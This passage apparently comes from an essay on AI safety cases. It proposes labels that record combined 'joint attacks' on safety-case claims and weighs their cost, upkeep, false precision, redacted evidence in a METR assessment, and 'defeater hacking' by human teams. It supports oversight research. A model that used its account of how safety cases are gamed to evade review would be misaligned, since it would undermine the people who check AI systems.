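Reviewers already have too much to write. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that complete documentation takes considerable time and resources, and they do not aim for it even with 24 fields. The proposed label has eight fields, and a program can fill in the first four from the graph. If a safety case has 30 joint attacks and each of the other four fields takes five minutes to fill in, reviewers will spend 10 hours on the labels.

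That is a real drawback, and for a small system the labels may not be worth writing. It makes sense to label only joint attacks, since a single defeater usually has an obvious answer, and only those on claims that the top claim depends on. Gohar and colleagues suggest using their cards first where one team develops the system and another maintains it. The same advice applies to labels, because a maintainer is the person most likely to change B without knowing that C depends on it.

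Keeping the labels up to date may be harder than writing them. If a company releases a model every few weeks, many labels will reopen each time, and tired reviewers may start to renew them without looking. Precise entries in the version field reduce the number that reopen. But when the evidence concerns one model's abilities, as with K, somebody has to look at it again, and a company that skips this to save time or money is relying on evidence it has not checked.

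The objection about false precision is stronger, because a table with eight completed fields looks more certain than a paragraph of prose based on the same evidence. The evidence field should therefore keep the reviewer's own confidence, in words such as "best guess" or "plausible". The label should not add an overall score, because nobody has shown how to combine a search of 12 kinds of weather with a judgement about a document.

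The evidence may also be secret. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The label needs a similar entry, such as "METR has seen this evidence, but it is not public". Without one, readers might assume from a completed field that anyone could check the evidence.

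The last field is the easiest to abuse. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out, misclassifies or selects defeaters to make its case look robust. A team could do the same with combinations by checking thousands of harmless pairs and reporting the total. The field should instead list the assumptions the reviewers examined and the kinds of combination they left out.
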